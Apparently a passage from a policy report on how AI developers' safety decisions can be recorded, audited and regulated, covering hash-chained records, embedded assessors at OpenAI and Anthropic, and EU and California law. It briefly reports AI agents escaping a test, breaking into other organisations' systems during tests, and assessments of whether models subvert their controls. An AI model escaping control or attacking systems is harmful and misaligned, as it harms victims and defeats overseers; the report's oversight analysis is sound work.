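Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. Suppose a company has 100 records and somebody edits number 40. All the hashes from h(40) to h(100) change. If the company holds the only copy of the chain, it can recalculate those 61 hashes in less than a second and nobody will know. But if it gave h(100) to an outside body before the edit, the new value won't match the deposited one, and the outside body will know that someone has altered, removed or inserted a record. The hash reveals nothing about the records' contents, provided that the company includes a random string in each record to prevent guessing.

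The company can prove more about timing if it deposits hashes more often. In the example, the vice-president approved the release at 5.40 pm on 17 June and an engineer opened access at 9 am the next day. A deposit every midnight would show that the approval existed at least nine hours before access opened. If the company deposited a hash only on Sundays, the next deposit would be on 21 June. It could then have written the approval on Friday 19 June, after access opened, and the chain would not reveal this.

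The chain can't prove that its records are true or complete. If the vice-president falsely claims to have read the biologist's results, the chain preserves the false claim. If she approves another release by phone and nobody records it, the numbering has no gap. The company could even keep a second, undisclosed chain. To find missing records, the auditor still has to compare the chain with the list of deployments compiled from the serving logs.

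### What written records cost

People write differently when they expect a regulator or an opposing lawyer to read what they write. A tester who would tell a colleague that a filter is "useless" may write that it "presents opportunities for improvement", or may phone instead. An auditor can sometimes spot this. If 38 of 40 releases have "no material concerns" entered at the challenge stage, staff are probably making their real objections elsewhere. Letting only a few people read the full record should help, but only if employees believe the restriction will hold.

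Their caution is reasonable, because a record that names the person who overrode a warning would help anyone suing the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare an official who fears blame to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge the official on whether he disclosed the evidence and answered the warning, whatever the outcome, but they accept that this only reduces the problem. Such a record can also protect a careful manager whose decision turned out badly and who would otherwise have to rely on colleagues' memories.

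Legal privilege is harder to deal with. In the United States it generally lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company could not use privilege to hide when access to a model began, which its logs would record, but it could well withhold a lawyer's memo on whether the model needed review. In the disputed case of GPT-4 Turbo, such a memo might be the best evidence of whether the lawyers had exempted the model. Copying a lawyer into every safety discussion doesn't make all of it privileged, but an auditor who can't go to court has little means of challenging a company that claims it does. Even a company willing to share a privileged memo may hesitate, because showing it to an outsider can end its protection in later lawsuits.

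A company can avoid much of this by keeping the legal analysis out of the decision record. The entry would show who treated the model as exempt, when, and under which rule, and the lawyers would keep the memo.

Records also take time. If five people each spend two hours on the record for a release, 40 releases a year take 400 hours, which is little work for a company of any size. At the same rate, 3,000 internal permissions would take 30,000 hours, or the work of about 17 full-time staff. It makes more sense to write one full record for the rule that governs routine permissions, and separate records for exceptions. An urgent security fix shouldn't wait for five people to write a record. The person who approves it can take a minute or two before acting to enter a name, a time and a one-line reason, then complete the record the next day under its true date.

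## What auditors and embedded assessors can see

Someone who did not make the decisions should review the records of them, even when those records are complete. A company's internal auditors can look almost anywhere, but they usually report only to the board. Outside assessors can report to the public, but they see only what the company agrees to show them unless a law gives them more access. In 2026 a few outsiders began working inside AI developers' offices as embedded assessors, under agreements with very different terms.

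### How much an auditor takes on trust

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for outside audits. They want auditors to use deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover internal deployment and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as its products. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a model's filters work and conclude that the company's release process works too.

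Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor examines | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes. It is the best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
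| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states | More non-public information, and risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that matters, because the auditor can rule out significant deception | The same range, deeply enough to expose a company that is hiding something | No |

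The proposed access includes model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors would get more access as the audit's scope and level increased.

In the earlier example, the safety team's quota fell from 500 processors to 200. An AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's statement that the quarterly plan required the cut. An AAL-2 auditor would probably compare the statement with the plan, the scheduler's change history and the team's own account. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to rule out that someone wrote the plan after the cut, or that the company kept a second pool of processors outside the scheduler, which nobody can do yet.

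AAL-2 is probably enough to detect that staff have stopped consulting a committee, because people then have little reason to falsify anything. It wouldn't reliably catch deception like that in the Australian tax case, where a director backed his story with a volume of contrived documents.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding when those conditions change. For instance, a finding that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed every covered release up to 30 June would no longer be a reliable guide to current practice once the company rewrote its framework. They suggest periodic deep reviews for matters that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

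### Internal audit and the board

By professional convention, the head of internal audit reports to the board or its audit committee on all substantive matters, and to an executive only on administrative ones such as expenses. The board approves the audit plan and budget, decides whether to hire or dismiss the head, and meets the head without managers present. Without these protections, an executive who disliked a finding could cut the budget of the team that made it.

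An auditor of a compute plan at OpenAI would do better to send the audit to the Safety and Security Committee than to the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, who may have approved the plan themselves.

Internal auditors can check things that outsiders usually can't. They can read a lawyer's advice with little risk of ending its legal protection. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, an internal auditor could probably have found out whether the lawyers had exempted the model from review. Internal auditors can also search staff messages and customer records under the company's ordinary confidentiality rules. And they stay all year, so they can read a compute plan in January and check in August how it affected the release.

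Internal auditors are less independent in other ways, because they are employees, often with shares in the company, and may later want a job in the department they are auditing. Few have the expertise to judge a test for dangerous abilities. They also normally publish nothing, so if the board ignores a finding, the public won't hear of it.

Stelling and colleagues found that AI developers' published frameworks make little use of auditors or embedded assessors. Some developers surely have auditors for their finances, but under most of the frameworks, these auditors don't review model releases. If they did, internal auditors could check every release, and an outside assessor could repeat some of the checks and ask the board what it did about bad results.

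### From testing models to working inside the company

Outside assessment of AI developers began with tests of models. The nonprofit METR took part in early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under confidentiality agreements.

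OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still defined third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models". An assessor who follows that definition has no reason to ask who approved a release.

The Hugging Face breach gave outsiders a strong argument for more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. It concludes that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

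METR's access to AI companies had expanded by October through three arrangements. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies at once. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI for a pilot. Reuters reported the pilot's terms on 22 October. It also covered an agreement with METR that Anthropic had announced a week earlier.

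| | Frontier Risk Report | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission | OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, as it stood on 21 July | Anthropic's models, incidents, risks and safety practices |
| Duration | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026, with no end date reported |
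| Staff | A METR team | One researcher from each organisation | Six METR employees |
| Systems | Each company's most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and information on how staff use and monitor AI | Internal code and documents, read with an escort on devices that stayed at OpenAI | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
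| Private interviews | None reported | Contact with some technical staff, but no reported right to speak to them alone | Staff encouraged to share information, but no reported right to private interviews |
| Publication | No company could veto the report, but any could leave beforehand without the public knowing | OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary | Anthropic cannot veto findings |
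| Redaction | Each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information | OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not independently disclose that it had | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Does it reach decision-making? | Only how companies use and monitor AI | No, only safeguards | Yes, potentially |

METR acknowledges that the terms affected its *Frontier Risk Report*. Companies could withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether only four joined or a fifth joined and left. METR also depends on good working relationships with developers, and it says this affected smaller choices, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and says that, except where the report notes it, no company removed anything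 important to those conclusions.

Better publication terms on one project did not carry over to the next. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Anyone citing an assessor's report therefore needs to know the terms for that report.

The Anthropic agreement comes closest to what a check on decision-making would need, because METR can publish its findings on the company's practices. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If staff do, METR may learn, for example, that a product meeting settles most releases before the review committee sees them. However, METR's access resembles that of the risk assessment teams, who may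 not see the compute budget or the board's papers themselves.

The three excluded categories could also matter. Reuters reports that they "remain off limits", while UA.News lists the same three as grounds for redaction. METR may never know that someone claimed an exemption if it can't see a lawyer's memo on whether a model needed review. Reading the memo, even without being able to publish it, would at least let METR avoid reporting a bypass that the memo would explain.

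On 20 October and 5 November, METR published external reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Both reviews concern Anthropic's written argument about what its models might do, so METR mainly tested the company's reasoning and didn't trace who made a decision.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which builds tools for studying the inside of AI models). Apollo published its own account of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

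| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of monitoring under discussion | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Watching and debugging training runs |
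| Duration | Four months | No length reported | Six weeks from early December | No length reported |
| Staff | Six | No number reported | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
| Systems | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and logs | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
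| Private interviews | Conversations with staff whom OpenAI authorises | None reported | Conversations with researchers whom OpenAI approves | None reported |
| Publication | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Terms not reported | One report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request removal of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Terms not reported | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | Terms not reported |
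| Does it reach decision-making? | No, only models and safeguards | No, only models and safeguards | Not in the first six weeks | No, only models |

OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in 2027, which would include information on how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions, according to an OpenAI post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi. They have not settled the details, so Transluce could receive the actual documents for several releases, with their dates, or a presentation by the head of safety. Only the documents would let Transluce check whether a bad result had ever changed a launch.

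Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee would otherwise get most of its information from managers, so the findings give it some that managers haven't filtered.

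Apollo's terms on staff conversations are stricter. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can speak with, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

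Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitoring tool during a training run because the run was behind schedule. Apollo could independently confirm from logs that the tool was off, but probably not who wanted it off or why. It would need OpenAI's attestation for those details. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said. The rule sensibly keeps one employee's mistaken remark from appearing in a public report as fact, but it most restricts evidence about who decided something and why, which often exists only in people's memories.

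### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

After Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that before he left he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

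Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and often approves the individual team members. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

OpenAI replies that it has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said the assessments also support its commitments under September's White House accord, in which it agreed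 to independent assessments of its safety controls.

The critics are right about access in this phase. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's reply is mostly about timing. If the first phase led to employee-like access, OpenAI would have kept its pledge late rather than broken it. The 2027 assessment will be an early test of whether it does.

Confidentiality is a real problem for both companies. Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. Anthropic became more open as its talks went on, though it still gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR. It plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest will need its approval to publish. But its agreement with METR suggests that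 a developer can protect its main secrets without approving each employee an assessor speaks to.

Mowshowitz makes a different criticism. He welcomes the agreements as a first step and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well, but he correctly points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, Apollo might show that a model tried to evade its controls without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group received a report before OpenAI released the model. Transluce's review of safety documents may touch on such questions, but its stated subject is the quality of the tests.

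Companies also have less reason to keep this kind of evidence confidential. An assessor could compare when 40 releases were approved with when they were first accessed, without learning anything about how the models work. Compute records are more sensitive because they reveal what a company plans to build. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read such material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

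On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether models can act against users. The article's summary attributes this doubt to Nightingale's researchers instead. It is also unclear whether "narrowed" refers to a new restriction or to the terms Apollo accepted in November. Apollo kept the right to explain the limits publicly, so its reports should clarify this.

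### What METR asked for

METR had published a proposal for this kind of work on 14 October, a month before OpenAI's announcement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three questions:

- *Alignment.* What do a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and could training be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour?
- *Control.* Could AI agents inside the company do serious harm without anyone catching them?
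- *Research acceleration.* How much is AI speeding up the company's own progress?

According to Reuters, METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It said assessors running experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assessment is "less expansive" than the alignment part of the proposal, which would involve a broad survey of misbehaviour. METR will study one training run and, within the agreed limits, can choose its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more.

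Even if OpenAI had accepted the whole proposal, none of the three questions would have directly covered who makes decisions. But investigating an incident would often raise closely related questions. To find out why agents escaped from a test, METR would want to know who approved the test, what warnings that person had seen, and whether anyone could have stopped it. An assessor could pursue this through private interviews, but with only transcripts and checkpoints, it could probably establish only what the agents did.

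Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. She would still like outsiders to do this work eventually.

Her objection applies mainly to judgments about models. Auditors can check whether a named person approved a release before customers gained access without any new science, using the kind of evidence they already use elsewhere. So far the embedded assessors have mostly taken on the scientifically harder questions, which is understandable because those questions concern the larger danger and the assessors are AI researchers. But the easier checks on decision-making remain largely undone.

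### Who pays the assessors and who chooses them

If a company pays for a review and may hire the same assessor again next year, the assessor could lose future work by criticising it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

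METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, according to its page About METR, but it uses significant amounts of free computing on companies' models. Foundations and other donors pay for most of its work. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of compute and provides devices and desks. Transluce will report its conditions using AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

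Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture might still do honest work, as accounting firms usually do for clients who pay them, but an adverse finding could cost it much more than the evaluation fee.

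Goodfire's independence is hard to judge. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a technical partner than an auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

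Even an assessor that takes no money needs the company's consent to get in. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them, and METR has said that it values its relationships with them. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that criticism ends these relationships. In May METR concluded that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. Still, one example can't show what would happen after a finding that embarrassed a chief executive or delayed a launch.

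Some of the people who recommend audits have a stake in them. Several of those listed on *Frontier AI Auditing* work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do the audits. They also know better than most what companies have refused to show. Government-mandated audits would make auditors less dependent on a company's consent, but the company might still pay them.

### What six people can cover

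Anthropic has compared its agreement with METR to the resident examiners at large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison works against the company, because banks get large teams and examiners have decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add assessors as its models become more capable. John Strand, of Black Hills Information Security, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

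Krell is right if the task is to check everything. For the narrower task of tracing important decisions, six may be enough. Suppose each person works 1,750 hours a year, which gives the team 10,500. With invented but plausible figures, a year's work might look like this:

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every major release | 40 releases × 60 hours | 2,400 |
| Compare compute budgets, quotas and logs | 12 months × 100 hours | 1,200 |
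| Interview staff and check their accounts | 150 interviews × 6 hours | 900 |
| Total | | 4,500 |

That would take about 43% of the team's time. The remaining 6,000 hours would have to cover experiments on models, internal deployments, incidents and report writing. A team that started with the experiments could easily run out of time for the rest. Apollo's six people have only four months, or about 3,500 hours, to assess four difficult claims about models.

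Outside investigators can receive more material than they can read themselves, as happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand.

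Software is more dependable for simple comparisons of approval and access times. An embedded team could run such a comparison each week and spend its limited interview time on the exceptions. The team would need access to the approvals file and the serving logs. None of OpenAI's four assessors is known to have that access.

Assessors also need their findings to reach someone who can act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions. A company could test whether they do by recording how it responded to each finding. Suppose assessors reported in March that a committee was receiving its papers only an hour before meetings. In September they could check whether the papers were arriving earlier and whether the committee had started changing any proposals.

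## What regulators can require and inspect

Embedded assessors see only what a developer agrees to show them, but regulators can demand records the developer would rather withhold and punish it for false answers. Whether these powers help regulators find out who made a decision depends on what the law requires the developer to disclose, what it must be able to demonstrate, and whether regulators can question staff as well as read files.

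The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and another for AI systems, the products built on models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has older powers over nearly every kind of company.

| Regime | Must the developer name who decides? | Must it show that people followed the procedure? | Can the authority demand records or interviews? | What follows a false statement? |
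|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | Not under the Act, but signatories of the Code of Practice must allocate responsibility for risk | Signatories must have their risk processes assessed and report the results to the board | Records yes, interviews no | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU rules for certain systems | Not under the inspection powers | Only when the AI Office asks | Both, with inspections limited to premises in the EU | A fine under a separate article |
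| California, SB 53 | No, but it must describe its internal governance | It must follow its framework, but files no proof | Not under SB 53, but the attorney general has a general power to subpoena both | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, but it must describe its internal governance | As in California | Through the attorney general's general powers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
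| FTC | No | No | Both | A possible deception case, and criminal liability for knowingly lying to the agency |

None of these regimes makes a developer publish the name of the person who approves a release or divides its compute.

### Europe's powers over models

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission ask a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) for the documentation the Act makes it keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, the information it wants and the deadline. The article covers written answers and documents, and does not give anyone the power to interview engineers.

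"Any other information" could include meeting minutes, a launch plan or the change history of a compute quota. But the Commission has to connect each record to a legal duty. That is easy for a test result, because providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. It is harder for a message about a launch date, because the Act lets the company choose who makes that decision.

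If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a serious risk, *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the source code. Under its procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can also include the weights, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

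On paper, this access goes well beyond what OpenAI gave any of its embedded assessors, and it doesn't depend on the company's consent. But it covers only a model, so evaluators might discover that customers are using a different copy from the one staff tested and still not know who chose the launch date.

Before demanding access, the AI Office can invite the company to a "structured dialogue" about its testing, safeguards and other internal procedures. This is the closest thing to an interview in the rules for AI models. The company can presumably choose whom to send, and *Article 101*, which sets the fines, doesn't list declining an invitation as an offence.

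Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model for ignoring a request for information or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

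The procedure is slow, partly to protect the accused. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. An irregular approval would probably not meet this test without evidence that the model was dangerous.

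### Inspections, but only of some products

The AI Office's powers over some AI systems are closer to those of a bank examiner. Under Article 75, it alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT appears to be one of these systems.

For these systems, ai-act-law.eu's copy of *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* lists the powers missing from the model rules. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms, ask staff to explain a document and record the answers. They can also order a company to keep documents, which would matter if its staff used disappearing messages.

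Officials can inspect only premises in the EU, so they could visit OpenAI's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco, where most of the people who decide on releases work. An inspection also has to concern a suspected breach of the rules for AI systems, whereas the duty to assess severe risks falls on providers of AI models.

Evidence collected under one set of rules may still be usable under the other. The AI Office can use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but the same regulation contains the rules for models. If officials investigating ChatGPT found an email proving that a launch date was fixed early, the Commission could argue that it may use the email in a case about the model. The company would argue that this evades the limits on the Commission's powers over models.

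### The Code of Practice and compute

The clearest rule on compute comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under Commitment 8, signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the company and to give those people appropriate resources. These include computing power, staff, money and information, and the company's management body is responsible for overseeing how they are allocated.

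A safety team with 1% of a developer's processors could have a complaint under the Code, but it would have to show that 1% was inappropriate for the risks, and the Code sets no figure. An auditor can check whether the board oversaw how compute was divided. If the board's papers for a year never mention the safety team's compute, the company would struggle to show that oversight, whatever the right share was.

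*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that Commitment 8 also requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing its risk processes, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The signatory can use its own auditors or hire outsiders. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers' existing checks covered governance or compliance with their own frameworks.

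For each model, signatories also send the AI Office a report that must describe how the company decided to go ahead. This may be the most useful provision for an auditor, because it produces an account of one decision instead of a general policy. A vague account would be hard to disprove, but the AI Office can ask follow-up questions under Article 91.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has separate headings for responsibilities and resources. OpenAI's published frameworks have no section on resources. A signatory may have put details about resources in the version it gives the AI Office, so their absence from a public summary doesn't prove a breach.

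A company that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI still has to comply with the AI Act by other means. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission plans to trust signatories more and to send more requests for information to other companies, of which Meta was the best known. The policy makes sense as an incentive, but a signature shows only what a company has agreed to do, and trusting signatories more could mean checking less often whether they do it.

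### What the Commission has asked so far

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them that month. Euractiv first reported their use in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, after the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed it.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act to send two sets of requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The first asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24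 August, which is more likely because his firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which created some doubt about whether companies had to reply. A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but any answer it gives must be true. Article 91 contains no such exception for requests about models, and Article 101 allows a fine for not answering, so a provider that treated the August letter as optional would have risked a fine.

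The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent the two companies further questions about these incidents on Friday 6 November. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe.

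Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had answered the first questions and had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, in which case even a truthful answer to a request would be incomplete.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes this as an investigation, but Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could open investigations later.

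The companies may also argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face breach. Some lawyers disagree, and the courts may have to settle it. Under the official's reading, the Commission has no authority over a model that is tested and shelved without ever leaving the company, or over the decision to spend compute on it. If the model goes on sale, the Commission can try to ask about its history.

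None of the reported questions concerns who approved a release or a test, so nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to a request for its launch plans or committee papers. The omission is understandable a few months into enforcement, with agents attacking real companies.

### California's SB 53 and its whistleblowers

California relies mainly on holding companies to their own promises. CalMatters summarises SB 53 as requiring large developers to "write, implement" and publish a framework. The word "implement" matters to an auditor because it makes the law apply to a company's practice as well as to the text of its framework.

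A developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries may be the only regular notice a government gets about an unreleased model. But a summary could describe the risks accurately without mentioning who approved the internal use.

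Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator can therefore ask for a specific document that the company was legally required to keep.

BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Companies are classed as large if their revenue exceeds $500 million, so one violation would cost a large company at most 0.2% of its revenue, compared with up to 3% in Europe. The company may worry more about publicity and the risk of further lawsuits.

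This approach penalises precision, because a developer that writes "must be reviewed" can more easily break its framework than one that writes "may be reviewed". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It also questioned whether a law centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks.

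The statute protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the statute. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter.

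An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the burden of proof shifts to the developer once the employee makes an initial case, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Nobody else can sue privately under the statute, so a customer or rival who suspects a false statement has to persuade the attorney general to act.

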